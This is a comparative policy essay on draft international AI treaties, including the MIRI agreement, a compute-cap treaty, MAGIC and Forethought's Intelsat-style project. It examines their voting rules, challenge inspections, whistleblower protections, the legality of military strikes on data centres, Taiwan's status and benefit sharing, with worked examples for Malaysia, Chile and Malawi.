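In the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves short-notice inspections and appoints the Director-General. The Director-General runs the technical body for a four-year term, which the council can renew once. The council acts only when all its members agree. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

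Neither country could raise the training cap without the other's approval, but tightening the limits would be just as hard. If researchers found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the Director-General could lower the cap at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore weaken the ban by withholding its approval.

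Deadlock could also stop the organisation from working at all. Article III provides no acting head if the two governments cannot agree on a Director-General, and it does not extend the previous year's budget if they cannot agree on a new one. Only council members pay for the regular budget, which makes membership cheap for poorer states but would let either of the two governments cripple the technical body by refusing to pay.

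The council can invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but those parties cannot vote. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI development. Under the current rules, each new member would also have a veto.

### Fifteen members without vetoes

The online draft gives every party one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. The conference adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's fifteen members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats. MIRI included them because it thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without the same five countries, but it did not give them the veto they have in the Security Council.

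Most council decisions need a simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. When the Director-General proposes a technical change, members have 24 hours to reach consensus before they vote. The council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General or to exempt a project from the training cap.

The ten elected members make up exactly two-thirds of the council, so by voting together they could approve an exemption over the objections of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country ratifying a treaty that allows this.

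Oddly, the voting rules require ten votes to exempt one hospital from the cap, but only a majority to raise the cap for everyone once the Director-General has proposed it. MIRI suggests in its notes that negotiators could set a different procedure for each kind of rule, depending on its importance and how quickly the technology might change. Negotiators could then make the cap harder to raise than to lower.

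### Bodies without voting rules

The compute-cap treaty would eventually let its agency adjust the thresholds, but Miotti leaves the agency's membership, voting rules and funding to later negotiations. Until the agency exists, the parties would meet in Geneva every year to review the cap, though no article specifies how they would adopt a new figure. Leaving these questions open makes the treaty easier to sign because governments can put off their hardest argument, but the cap might stay fixed while they negotiate.

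*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that the MAGIC consortium enforce the global cap and supervise large training runs below it, either directly or through regulators it has certified. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for shutting down dangerous AI. Regulators would hold drills to measure how quickly they can halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Miotti says this would bring advanced AI under democratic oversight, but he does not explain how countries would vote.

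Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the moratorium but admit only selected researchers to the most advanced work. The consortium would screen candidates for security risks and conflicts of interest, select them for their expertise, and try to represent many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site for the laboratory, partly because it has strong relations with both the United States and China.

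MAGIC would build the most powerful models itself while stopping everyone else from doing so, which would give its staff an incentive to judge their own work safe. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* lists the joint laboratory and the compliance commission as separate components. That could reduce the conflict of interest if different people ran them, but the letter does not specify who would appoint those people.

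### Votes in proportion to investment

The Forethought draft ties votes to money, an idea taken from Intelsat, the satellite organisation the draft is named after. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite network alone. It chose partners to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because other countries had to build or permit the ground stations.

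In 1964, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined, so nothing could pass without it.

On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

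The United States promised to renegotiate the Intelsat agreements in exchange for initial control of the satellite network. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and removing management of the network from COMSAT, the American company that had run it from the start.

In Forethought's AI version, the United States would receive 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. The draft reserves another 10% for countries that follow its rules on training, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get no votes. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on the values it learns.

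How well the two-thirds rule protects the other founders depends on whether unsold equity counts towards the total. If it does, the nine founders together have 52 + 15 = 67% of the votes, barely over two-thirds, so almost any one of them could block a major decision. If only the founders' own equity counts, the American share is:

52 ÷ (52 + 15) ≈ 78%

The United States could then make every major decision alone until other countries had bought voting equity worth more than 11% of the total. The treaty text does not specify which method applies. The original Intelsat formula, which required American votes plus a fixed share from other countries, would avoid this problem.

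Forethought's accompanying essay has stronger safeguards. Six of the nine founding members would also have to agree to major decisions. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that six countries would have to cooperate to unlock a model. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

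The treaty text contains none of those three safeguards. It does keep half the computing capacity in other founding countries, and an example it gives of a limit on the AI's values is that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. Negotiators who started from this text would need to restore the missing safeguards. Even then, half the data centres would be on American soil, where the government could try to disable the switches.

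Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share control when doing so serves its interests. It is weaker evidence of what that country would do if the technology made it far stronger than its partners. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made it easier for the United States to promise to accept a smaller vote later. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse a similar bargain if its lead in AI were growing.

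### A medical model above the cap

Suppose Malaysia's health ministry wants to train a model that finds early cancers in scans. The training would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap in both MIRI texts.

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could veto an exemption even if the Director-General judged the project safe. The council could invite Malaysia to argue its case, but Malaysia would have no vote. Article III does not require a government to give reasons for a veto, so either country could hold up the cancer model over an unrelated trade dispute.

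An exempted project might still need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, because Article IV does not clearly waive that requirement. Each country could therefore have two chances to refuse.

Under the online draft, the Director-General would make the same judgment about safety, but the ministry would then need ten council votes. Malaysia might hold one of the elected seats. The ministry could still win approval if the United States, China and three other members voted against it, but a sixth opponent would block it. If the council approved the training, the agency would supervise it.

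Malaysia would have fewer options under the compute-cap treaty, which has no medical exemption. It could only ask the other parties to raise the cap for everyone. Under MAGIC, the consortium would have to train the model in its own facility. The consortium might agree to do this, since Hausenloy and colleagues expect its early work to include narrow scientific problems such as curing cancer, but they do not describe how a country would apply. They also say the moratorium would not affect narrow medical systems, which is true only of systems below the cap.

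The Forethought draft requires approval only for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, so Malaysia could go ahead without it. The draft does not list approving a larger run as a major decision, so the United States could probably grant or refuse permission alone.

### Speed against legitimacy

The best argument for a small council is that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other countries decide what its rival may build. Scher and colleagues add that the rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree. Intelsat's history partly supports this. The United States kept the UN out of the negotiations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand equal votes. The members signed the interim agreements two years after Congress authorised the project.

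But a small council is not necessarily fast. Two rivals that must agree can argue indefinitely, whereas the fifteen members in the online draft would vote on a technical change after a day. A large council can decide quickly by majority vote, but only if its most powerful members give up their vetoes.

The strongest argument for sharing power more widely is the need for a check on the United States and China. Under the MIRI agreement, those two countries choose the Director-General and can remove them. If both wanted to train more powerful models for themselves, they could appoint someone willing to approve the exemptions, and no other party could outvote them. On the fifteen-member council, they would need eight more votes. Without such a check, the two strongest parties could excuse themselves from the rules after other countries had given up their own AI projects.

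Wider participation also helps enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a moratorium becomes more effective as more countries join, and that membership would give influence to states that an AI race would sideline. Those governments would have to search their own territory for hidden chips, and they may search less carefully if they have no say in the rules.

China may not prefer a council of two. In July 2025, it became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to a post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. The post recommends a treaty-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology.

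Negotiators could require the consent of both the United States and China, plus a majority of a wider council, to loosen the limits, but only the council majority to tighten them. This would stop the two powers from exempting themselves and let the council lower the cap as training methods improved. Both powers would probably resist letting other countries tighten the limits on them.

### Taiwan

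Controls on chips would have to cover Taiwan's factories, but China claims the island and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Full membership for Taiwan could therefore lead China to reject a treaty.

Both MIRI texts would copy the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is based on a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the IAEA and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could also declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

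This precedent suits the online draft better than the November text. The online draft would create an independent agency similar to the IAEA, but under the November text the United States and China would do much of the verification themselves. Taiwan might therefore have to admit Chinese government inspectors to TSMC's factories. The Executive Council, on which Taiwan would have no vote, could also limit chip production, which would give Beijing a say over one of Taiwan's most important industries.

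Article I of both texts creates a further difficulty by allowing only parties to have AI chips and the capacity to make them. Read literally, it would bar Taiwan from running its own chip factories. Any side agreement would have to treat Taiwan as a party for this purpose.

The compute-cap treaty does not mention Taiwan. It is open to "all States", and its depositary is the UN Secretary-General, who would almost certainly not accept a ratification from Taiwan.

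Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group but invites it to join later as "Chinese Taipei", in a list of "economic areas" that also includes China and the European Union. This wording avoids calling Taiwan a state, but it may also leave Taiwan without a vote, since the essay gives votes only to countries. TSMC could buy equity as a company, but it would not get a vote either.

Leaving Taiwan out also weakens the plan's check on American power. The other founders are supposed to gain leverage from their place in the chip supply chain, and Forethought's study of Intelsat names Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML as the suppliers that nobody can currently replace. Without Taiwan, that leverage would depend heavily on the Netherlands being willing to withhold ASML's machines.

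## Inspections, disputes and the use of force

Under the MIRI agreement, the two governments that set the limits also judge whether a country has broken them. Article X covers how evidence of a secret project reaches the Executive Council, and Article XI covers how the council handles an accusation. Article XII lets any party use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, to stop such a project.

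### A hidden data centre in Chile

Suppose Chile has joined the agreement and a mining company there hides 2,000 H100s in a disused processing plant. At the 50% efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could finish a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

The first sign might come from a foreign satellite that detects the plant's heat. The agreement relies mainly on countries' own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues say that giving an international body enough spying capability of its own would be unprecedented, and they think it unnecessary because any government that understood the danger would already be looking.

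A worker at a plant, such as an electrician, might also report a suspected violation. Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a party credible information, along with their family and close associates. Governments must stop employers and officials from sacking, blacklisting, threatening or imprisoning them, and a non-disclosure agreement cannot prevent them from reporting. Mistreating a whistleblower is a breach of the treaty.

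The government running the project may be the one most likely to retaliate against whistleblowers. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires parties to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and coordinate a safe route out. They added these clauses because the nuclear inspection rules do not protect informants. As precedents, they cite American laws that admitted up to 100 defectors a year from 1949 and offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists from 1992. They left out cash rewards, which might attract more informants but could look like paying people to betray their country.

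Article X lets the technical body reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but another clause requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese project under her own name, her report might go straight to Beijing. She would be safer reporting anonymously or telling another government directly. Negotiators could fix this by exempting informants' identities from the sharing rule.

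If Argentina hears about the plant, it can ask Chile for an explanation. Chile must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. Scher and colleagues want the process to move fast enough that countries will wait for a ruling before they use force. But five days is almost long enough to finish the training run, and asking might warn the company. Argentina can avoid this by immediately requesting a challenge inspection, which Article X allows when there is credible information.

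The council has no deadline for its decision, but once it approves an inspection, Chile must open the plant within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. They might catch a truck full of chips leaving that night, but they would miss one that left while Chile was preparing its answer.

The 24-hour deadline also depends on routine preparations that governments tend to neglect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 parties still had not told inspectors where they could enter the country, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

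No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the number. The limit protects governments from harassment, but in a country with hundreds of suspicious buildings, inspectors could use up all 20 before reaching the right one.

If the council finds that Chile broke the agreement, it can require extra monitoring, make Chile give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend that parties act under Article XII.

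### A veto over inspections

This procedure can work against Chile because Chile has no seat on the council. Every inspection needs consensus among the council's members, and no clause makes a member abstain when it is the suspect. If American intelligence found an undeclared data centre near Chengdu, China could refuse an inspection and block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same. In a dispute between the council's two members, nobody on it would be neutral, although MIRI describes it as a possible neutral arbitrator.

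Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has nearly the opposite voting rule. Under *Article IX* of the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The council may stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

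MIRI's online draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, falls between the two. Eight of the fifteen members of its council could approve an inspection of the United States or China over that country's objection.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI online draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Three-quarters needed to stop an inspection | Majority needed to approve one | Consensus needed to approve one |
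| Can the suspected state vote? | No | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes, if it has a seat |
| Who chooses the inspectors? | Director-General | Accuser and accused must both approve them | Accuser and accused must both approve them |
| Time to answer an inquiry | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Check on excessive requests | Council can consider charging an abusive accuser | 20 inspections a year per country | 20 inspections a year per country |

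Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function because, without a credible threat of detection, countries may fear that their rivals are cheating. Their commentary on the article does not discuss the veto. The two powers would probably find an agreement with a veto easier to sign. Each would still have its own spies, as well as inspectors at the other's monitored training runs, but those inspectors could not enter undeclared buildings.

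Removing the veto might not be enough. By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the rules favour the accuser. Governments instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions in Syria and several other countries. The convention is good evidence that states will accept a challenge inspection clause, but not that they will use it.

### When a party may attack

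Because of the veto, the agreement makes it procedurally easier to bomb a suspected data centre than to inspect it. An inspection needs American and Chinese approval in advance, whereas Article XII lets a single party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence take "Protective Actions" on its own, which the council reviews afterwards.

Protective Actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate. The party taking it must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. That party may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change.

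The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the owner verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

Even a company that secretly trained an oversized translation model could become a target, because of Article II's presumption about unauthorised training. The company's main protection would be the proportionality requirement. People living nearby would have less protection, since attackers would have to minimise civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

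Article XII also applies to countries that never joined the agreement and to those that have left it.

### Force and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. In *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent of the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, so Article XII cannot add a fourth exception.

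Consent is the best legal argument for a strike on a party. By ratifying Article XII, Chile arguably agreed in advance that others could destroy an illegal data centre on its territory. But Chile might dispute the evidence or withdraw its consent once the threat became real. Lawyers commonly regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory rule, which states cannot waive by agreement. A petition by international law scholars on Völkerrechtsblog quotes this view in condemning the 2025 attacks on Iran. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a rule is void. A court would have to decide whether consent given years earlier makes a strike lawful or is an attempt to waive the ban.

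This argument fails for a country that never joined. Suppose India stays out of the agreement, as it has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a company in Hyderabad trains a model above the cap. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article XII refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the agreement's limits, but those limits would not bind India.

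The parties' promise not to treat a strike as aggression would not bind India either. India has nuclear weapons and would keep its right of self-defence. Even if the parties called the strike protective, it could still start a war in the legal sense. In 2026, Iran bombarded the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and hit Amazon data centres there. An analysis in Just Security concluded that the bombardment undeniably began an international armed conflict with both states.

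The Security Council could lawfully authorise force against any country, including a non-party. Article XII mentions an appeal to the Security Council but does not require its approval for a strike. Negotiators could add that condition, at least for strikes on non-parties. Britain, France, Russia, the United States and China would then each have a veto over military action.

Article XII relies instead on self-defence. It cites Article 51 of the Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the International Court of Justice has read those words narrowly. Many lawyers would also allow a response to an attack that is about to happen. Even by that standard, Corn and Jensen thought China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on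 the United States.

They were writing about strategic competition, not human extinction, so MIRI could reply that superintelligence is a much graver threat and that by the time the harm was imminent, nobody could stop it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but it is weak as an interpretation of current law. The size of a danger does not make it an armed attack, and in the disaster MIRI fears most, the developer loses control of its own system without having planned to attack anyone.

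Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but the legality of those strikes is disputed. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) concludes that they were not lawful self-defence. Just Security recounts that the international lawyer Marko Milanovic called Israel's operation almost certainly illegal. Several members of the Security Council condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025).

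By contrast, the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the operation as a response to an imminent Iranian attack. That defence would be hard to apply to a company in Hyderabad that was not planning to attack anyone. The strikes show that governments will use force against a technology they fear, but do not establish a right to do so.

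Cyber sabotage is more likely to be legal. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations, including corrupting a rival's training data, do not amount to a use of force. Such operations might still break a separate rule against coercing another state in matters it is free to decide for itself. Sabotage that causes physical destruction is harder to defend. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, although no state had taken that position when Corn and Jensen wrote in early 2024.

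### Why the authors wrote it down

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and a government is less likely to risk a secret project if it knows how others may respond. They also argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to set written limits on when and how they do so. MIRI adds that the agreement should make war less likely by giving frightened governments other options first, including inspections and sanctions.

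MIRI's own *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance and describes a plausible future in which deterrence fails because some powerful actors want superintelligence too much. The coalition would then have to defeat their projects, by force if necessary. Explicit terms might still deter a hesitant government, but against a determined one, Article XII would serve mainly as permission to attack.

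Whether the written limits would prevent misuse depends on which country attacks. If Australia bombed a competitor's data centre on weak evidence, the council could condemn the strike and call for sanctions, but if the United States did the same, it could veto any finding against itself. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would restrain a great power better, because its council decides by majority. Under *Article XII*, that council must also report its review to the conference of all parties. Negotiators who kept the smaller council could at least bar a member from voting on its own conduct.

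### Breaches under the other drafts

The compute-cap treaty contains no sanctions and does not permit the use of force. Its parties must investigate credible threats and report suspected projects to the UN Security Council. They would also set up a hotline between national leaders and protect whistleblowers, though the text requires only "appropriate" protections and does not mention asylum. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, with no deadline, so a government hiding a data centre could prolong the talks until it had finished training. The treaty does avoid Article XII's conflict with the UN Charter, because it sends the worst cases to the Security Council, the only body that can lawfully authorise force.

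The remaining proposals contain even less procedure. The open letter linked to TAISC names no penalties, and MAGIC leaves its legal rules to others. The Forethought draft relies instead on the equity it reserves as a reward for countries that comply.

A draft agreement that eva b presented on the forum LessWrong would have middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race, band together to deter anyone from building superintelligence, including the United States and China. A commenter objected that the United States could pressure the members one at a time until they gave up. Alex Amadori, a co-author of the proposal, conceded that the first version had not addressed this and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Governments would have to fear these penalties more than American pressure, so Amadori thinks the plan ultimately depends on middle powers being deeply convinced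 of the danger.

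## Sharing benefits and joint research

Inspections and sanctions give a country reasons not to break a treaty, but few reasons to join one. To attract members, drafters offer four kinds of benefit: use of AI models, access to AI chips, money, and a place in joint research. Most of these offers would be hard to enforce, because the texts rarely specify who must provide what, or by when. (The CIGI proposal also aims to distribute AI's benefits worldwide, but through a framework convention.)

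### A duty to discuss sharing

Article VII of the compute-cap treaty, a single sentence, commits each party to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe and beneficial AI around the world. Parties must help look for such measures, but they do not have to supply models, chips or money. A government would breach the article by refusing to attend any talks, but probably not by attending and rejecting every plan.

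Miotti sets no deadline or budget and does not define which systems count as safe and beneficial. If Kenya thought the United States was stalling, it could ask for negotiations under the article on disputes, but the treaty names no court or council to rule on whether the United States had acted in good faith.

Even this loose duty might deter the countries that lead in AI, because they would have the most to give away. They would give up little while the cap is in force. The treaty forbids parties to transfer or use any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could share only smaller models, and developers already give many of those away. They could have to share far more if the future agency lifted the cap, since the benefits might then include those of human-level AI. An American government might not want to commit in advance to negotiating over those benefits. It could ask for a clause protecting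 its companies' ownership of their models, which would make Article VII even less useful to everyone else.

The clause is also a poor incentive to join. It would distribute benefits "globally", so a country could stay outside the treaty, ignore the cap and still expect a share. Negotiators could fix this by reserving the benefits for parties.

### Permission to use chips

The MIRI agreement's preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, in language modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no article covers sharing those benefits or obliges anyone to help a poorer country obtain them.

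The main benefit Scher and colleagues offer for joining is permission to have AI chips, since only parties may own them or normally buy more. The commentary describes the ability to make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join, so part of the benefit is that other countries will not sabotage or bomb a party's data centres while it obeys the rules.

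The accompanying paper suggests security and access to AI infrastructure as further incentives, but no article requires the United States or China to provide them. The agreement's carve-outs and its exemption for application-specific research are most useful to countries that already have the chips and engineers to use them. Article XIII also lets a model's owner refuse other parties access to the model during official tests.

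South Korea, with its large chip industry, would have a strong reason to sign, but a country with no chips would have much less reason. Whether or not it joined, its citizens could keep using chatbots hosted elsewhere, and its companies could rent monitored chips in a party's data centre. Scher and colleagues note that the parties could cut off both kinds of access for non-parties if necessary. The main incentive for the poorest countries might therefore be the threat of losing access they already have.

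### Investment and profit

The Forethought draft has the most specific terms. Members would contribute money, goods or services to the joint project and receive profits in proportion to their investment. They would have a say in its decisions and could buy frontier chips, meaning H100s or better. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also join and share in the profits.

Countries outside the project would share in its benefits if they were "in good standing", meaning they had not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and had not attacked any member, including by hacking. They would receive part of the profits and could buy new products developed with AI and API access to models the project had released. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty or persecute people in their territory. A country that lost its good standing would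 lose all of these benefits and protections and be unable to trade in anything related to AI.

Several of these terms are weaker than they appear. Forethought's essay describes the API access as cheap, but the treaty text has no provision on price. The text also provides for a fair share of "newly-valuable resources" without defining those resources or what would be fair. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was in good standing, and the draft includes no appeal process.

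The financial promise is definite enough to calculate. Countries in good standing would divide half of their reserved 10% of the equity equally and the other half by population. If all 195 countries qualified, the share for Malawi, which has about 22 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, would be:

5% ÷ 195 + 5% × (22 million ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ 0.026% + 0.013% = 0.039%

The table shows what three countries would receive if the project paid out $100 billion in profit.

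| Country | Population | Share of equity | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.026% | $26 million | $2,600 |
| Malawi | 22 million | 0.039% | $39 million | $1.80 |
| China | 1.4 billion | 0.88% | $880 million | $0.63 |

The half of the formula that treats states equally is very generous to tiny states but does little for China, the country whose restraint matters most to the plan. China would receive less than 1% of the profits in return for giving up its own attempt at AGI, while the United States would receive about 52%. China could join and buy more equity, but even if it bought all the equity on sale to later members, it would hold 23%.

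Payments might also be slow to arrive, because the draft does not require the project to pay out profits rather than spend them on the next training run. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

### Joint laboratories

TAISC's joint laboratory would be every country's only legal source of new models above 10²³ FLOP. The related open letter separately calls for access to safe models through APIs, but does not specify whether these would include the laboratory's models, what access would cost, or how a country could get its scientists hired there.

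Hausenloy and colleagues describe in more detail what members of MAGIC would gain. The consortium's early work on narrow scientific problems would extend the work of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Once the consortium had checked that a discovery was safe to release, it could share it with every member at almost no extra cost. It might also run a "compute bank", a central pool of chips that outsiders could use remotely under monitoring.

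If the research went well, MAGIC would move on to general-purpose systems that could automate much of the economy. Hausenloy and colleagues say members should share the resulting profits equitably, but they leave the mechanism for later. Sharing money would be much harder than sharing discoveries, because money paid to one country can't also go to another.

They cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent, and say it let developing countries obtain and produce lifesaving medicines. The example is awkward because TRIPS mainly requires countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, and poorer countries had to campaign for years for clearer rights to make exceptions. This history suggests that countries should settle the terms of sharing before they give up the right to develop a technology themselves.

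A country might also gain less than it hoped from having its scientists on the research staff. MAGIC would divide its scientists into separate groups, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Non-compete clauses would stop scientists from joining similar projects after they left. An engineer from Ghana who did important work at the consortium therefore could not go home and use the same skills to build up a national laboratory.

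The other drafts provide for less joint research. The compute-cap treaty's future agency would study how to control very powerful AI, but the treaty does not exempt it from the cap. Read literally, the treaty would require the parties to forbid the agency from building such systems on their territory. Forethought's project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and the treaty text gives members' scientists no right to take part. The MIRI agreement's technical body would lead research into better ways of monitoring chips, with the parties' support. No article in that agreement organises joint work on alignment, even though the halt is meant to allow time for it.

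Scher and colleagues mention a useful model for supporting researchers who lose their jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects to make them less likely to sell their knowledge. A similar centre could pay former AI developers to work on alignment, and the host country would gain skilled jobs. But the draft would only track where such researchers work, and does not promise them new jobs.

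Exempting a joint laboratory from a compute cap is a problem wherever the cap is set. If governments set it so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, they will want exemptions for their own important projects too. If they set it at a level above which nobody knows what a model might do, the laboratory should not exceed it either, because a system that escapes human control is dangerous whoever trained it.

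TAISC's upper limit on its laboratory is a partial answer. So is MAGIC's rule of stopping whenever it cannot prove a system safe, which is easier to follow without competitors. But nobody has such a proof for today's models, so a laboratory that followed MAGIC's rule might stay at the level of 2023 for a very long time, with few benefits to share beyond narrow scientific tools.

### What Malawi would receive

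Suppose Malawi has no AI data centres and its health ministry wants a system that can advise nurses in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. In the table, Malawi joins every arrangement except Forethought's, where it remains a non-member in good standing because it cannot afford a significant stake.

| Text | Models | Chips | Money | Joint research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Depends on an agency still to be negotiated |
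| TAISC open letter | API access to safe models, at an unspecified price | Nothing | Nothing | Possible role in the safety laboratory |
| MAGIC | Scientific results, and perhaps general-purpose AI later | Perhaps remote use of the compute bank | An unspecified share of later profits | Jobs for scientists who pass the selection |
| MIRI agreement | Continued use of existing models | Permission to buy them, with monitoring of larger clusters | Nothing | Nothing beyond work on monitoring chips |
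| Forethought draft | Permission to buy API access to released models | No frontier chips | About 0.04% of profits | Nothing |

Under the MIRI agreement, the ministry could start at once. It could further train an existing open model on Chichewa medical texts without asking permission, using less than 10²² FLOP and no more than 16 H100s. But Malawi would have to pay for the chips and engineers itself.

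Under the Forethought draft, the ministry could not buy even one H100 for this work. It would have to pay for access to whatever the project had released, though Malawi's share of the profits might eventually cover the cost. Malawi could gain the right to buy chips by becoming a member, but the draft doesn't say how large the "necessary investment" would be. If the project had to raise $1 trillion in equity for a single training run, a 0.1% stake would cost $1 billion.

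MAGIC might offer Malawi the most in the long run, particularly if the consortium found new treatments for disease, but its benefits are also the least certain for the ministry because those discoveries might never come. None of the five texts provides for electricity, internet connections or training for local staff, and few clinics would benefit from access to a model without them.

To make the offer more reliable, a drafter could set a minimum amount of free computing time for each low-income party, paid for by the richest members. Officials could measure and audit this computing time, and the chips could stay in monitored data centres.

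### Sharing benefits without spreading the technology

The four kinds of benefit carry different risks. Money for clinics or schools does not spread AI capability, but chips do, so both the MIRI agreement and the Forethought draft limit who may buy them. API access carries an intermediate risk. Users might train a smaller model on the model's answers, but they never hold a copy of the model and the operator can cut them off. Releasing a model's weights is the riskiest choice because nobody can reliably recall every copy.

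Safety research can also spread capability. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that achieves the same performance with a smaller, easier-to-control model. If MAGIC published it, someone might apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

Withholding dangerous discoveries is sensible, but it would make the promise of equal benefits hard to check. Outsiders could not tell whether the consortium had withheld a discovery because it was dangerous or because its most powerful members wanted to keep the advantage. An independent panel of scientists from several member countries, with access to the withheld work, could at least reduce suspicion about the consortium's motives.

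Countries that rely on an API also remain dependent on whoever runs it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. It urges countries it calls "bridge powers" to develop advanced AI together before their dependence on the two leading countries deepens. Governments worried about this dependence are unlikely to accept API access as fair compensation for giving up their own development, because the provider could withdraw it in a dispute. But offering access is only safe if the provider can cut off anyone who misuses it. A treaty could limit the grounds for cutting a country off and, except in an emergency, require notice.

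### Would a joint project end the race or win it?

MAGIC would try to end the AI race by making everyone else stop. In *Taking control*, Miotti argues that a global compute cap would let the consortium study powerful AI without being drawn into a dangerous competition. This works only if everyone obeys the cap. If a secret project elsewhere were catching up, member governments would press MAGIC to move faster, and it would struggle to keep its rule of stopping until it had proof of safety.

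Forethought's plan is closer to the United States winning the AI race. The essay openly says that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls. The plan would share benefits with outsiders to give them less reason to steal models, cut corners on safety or start a conflict.

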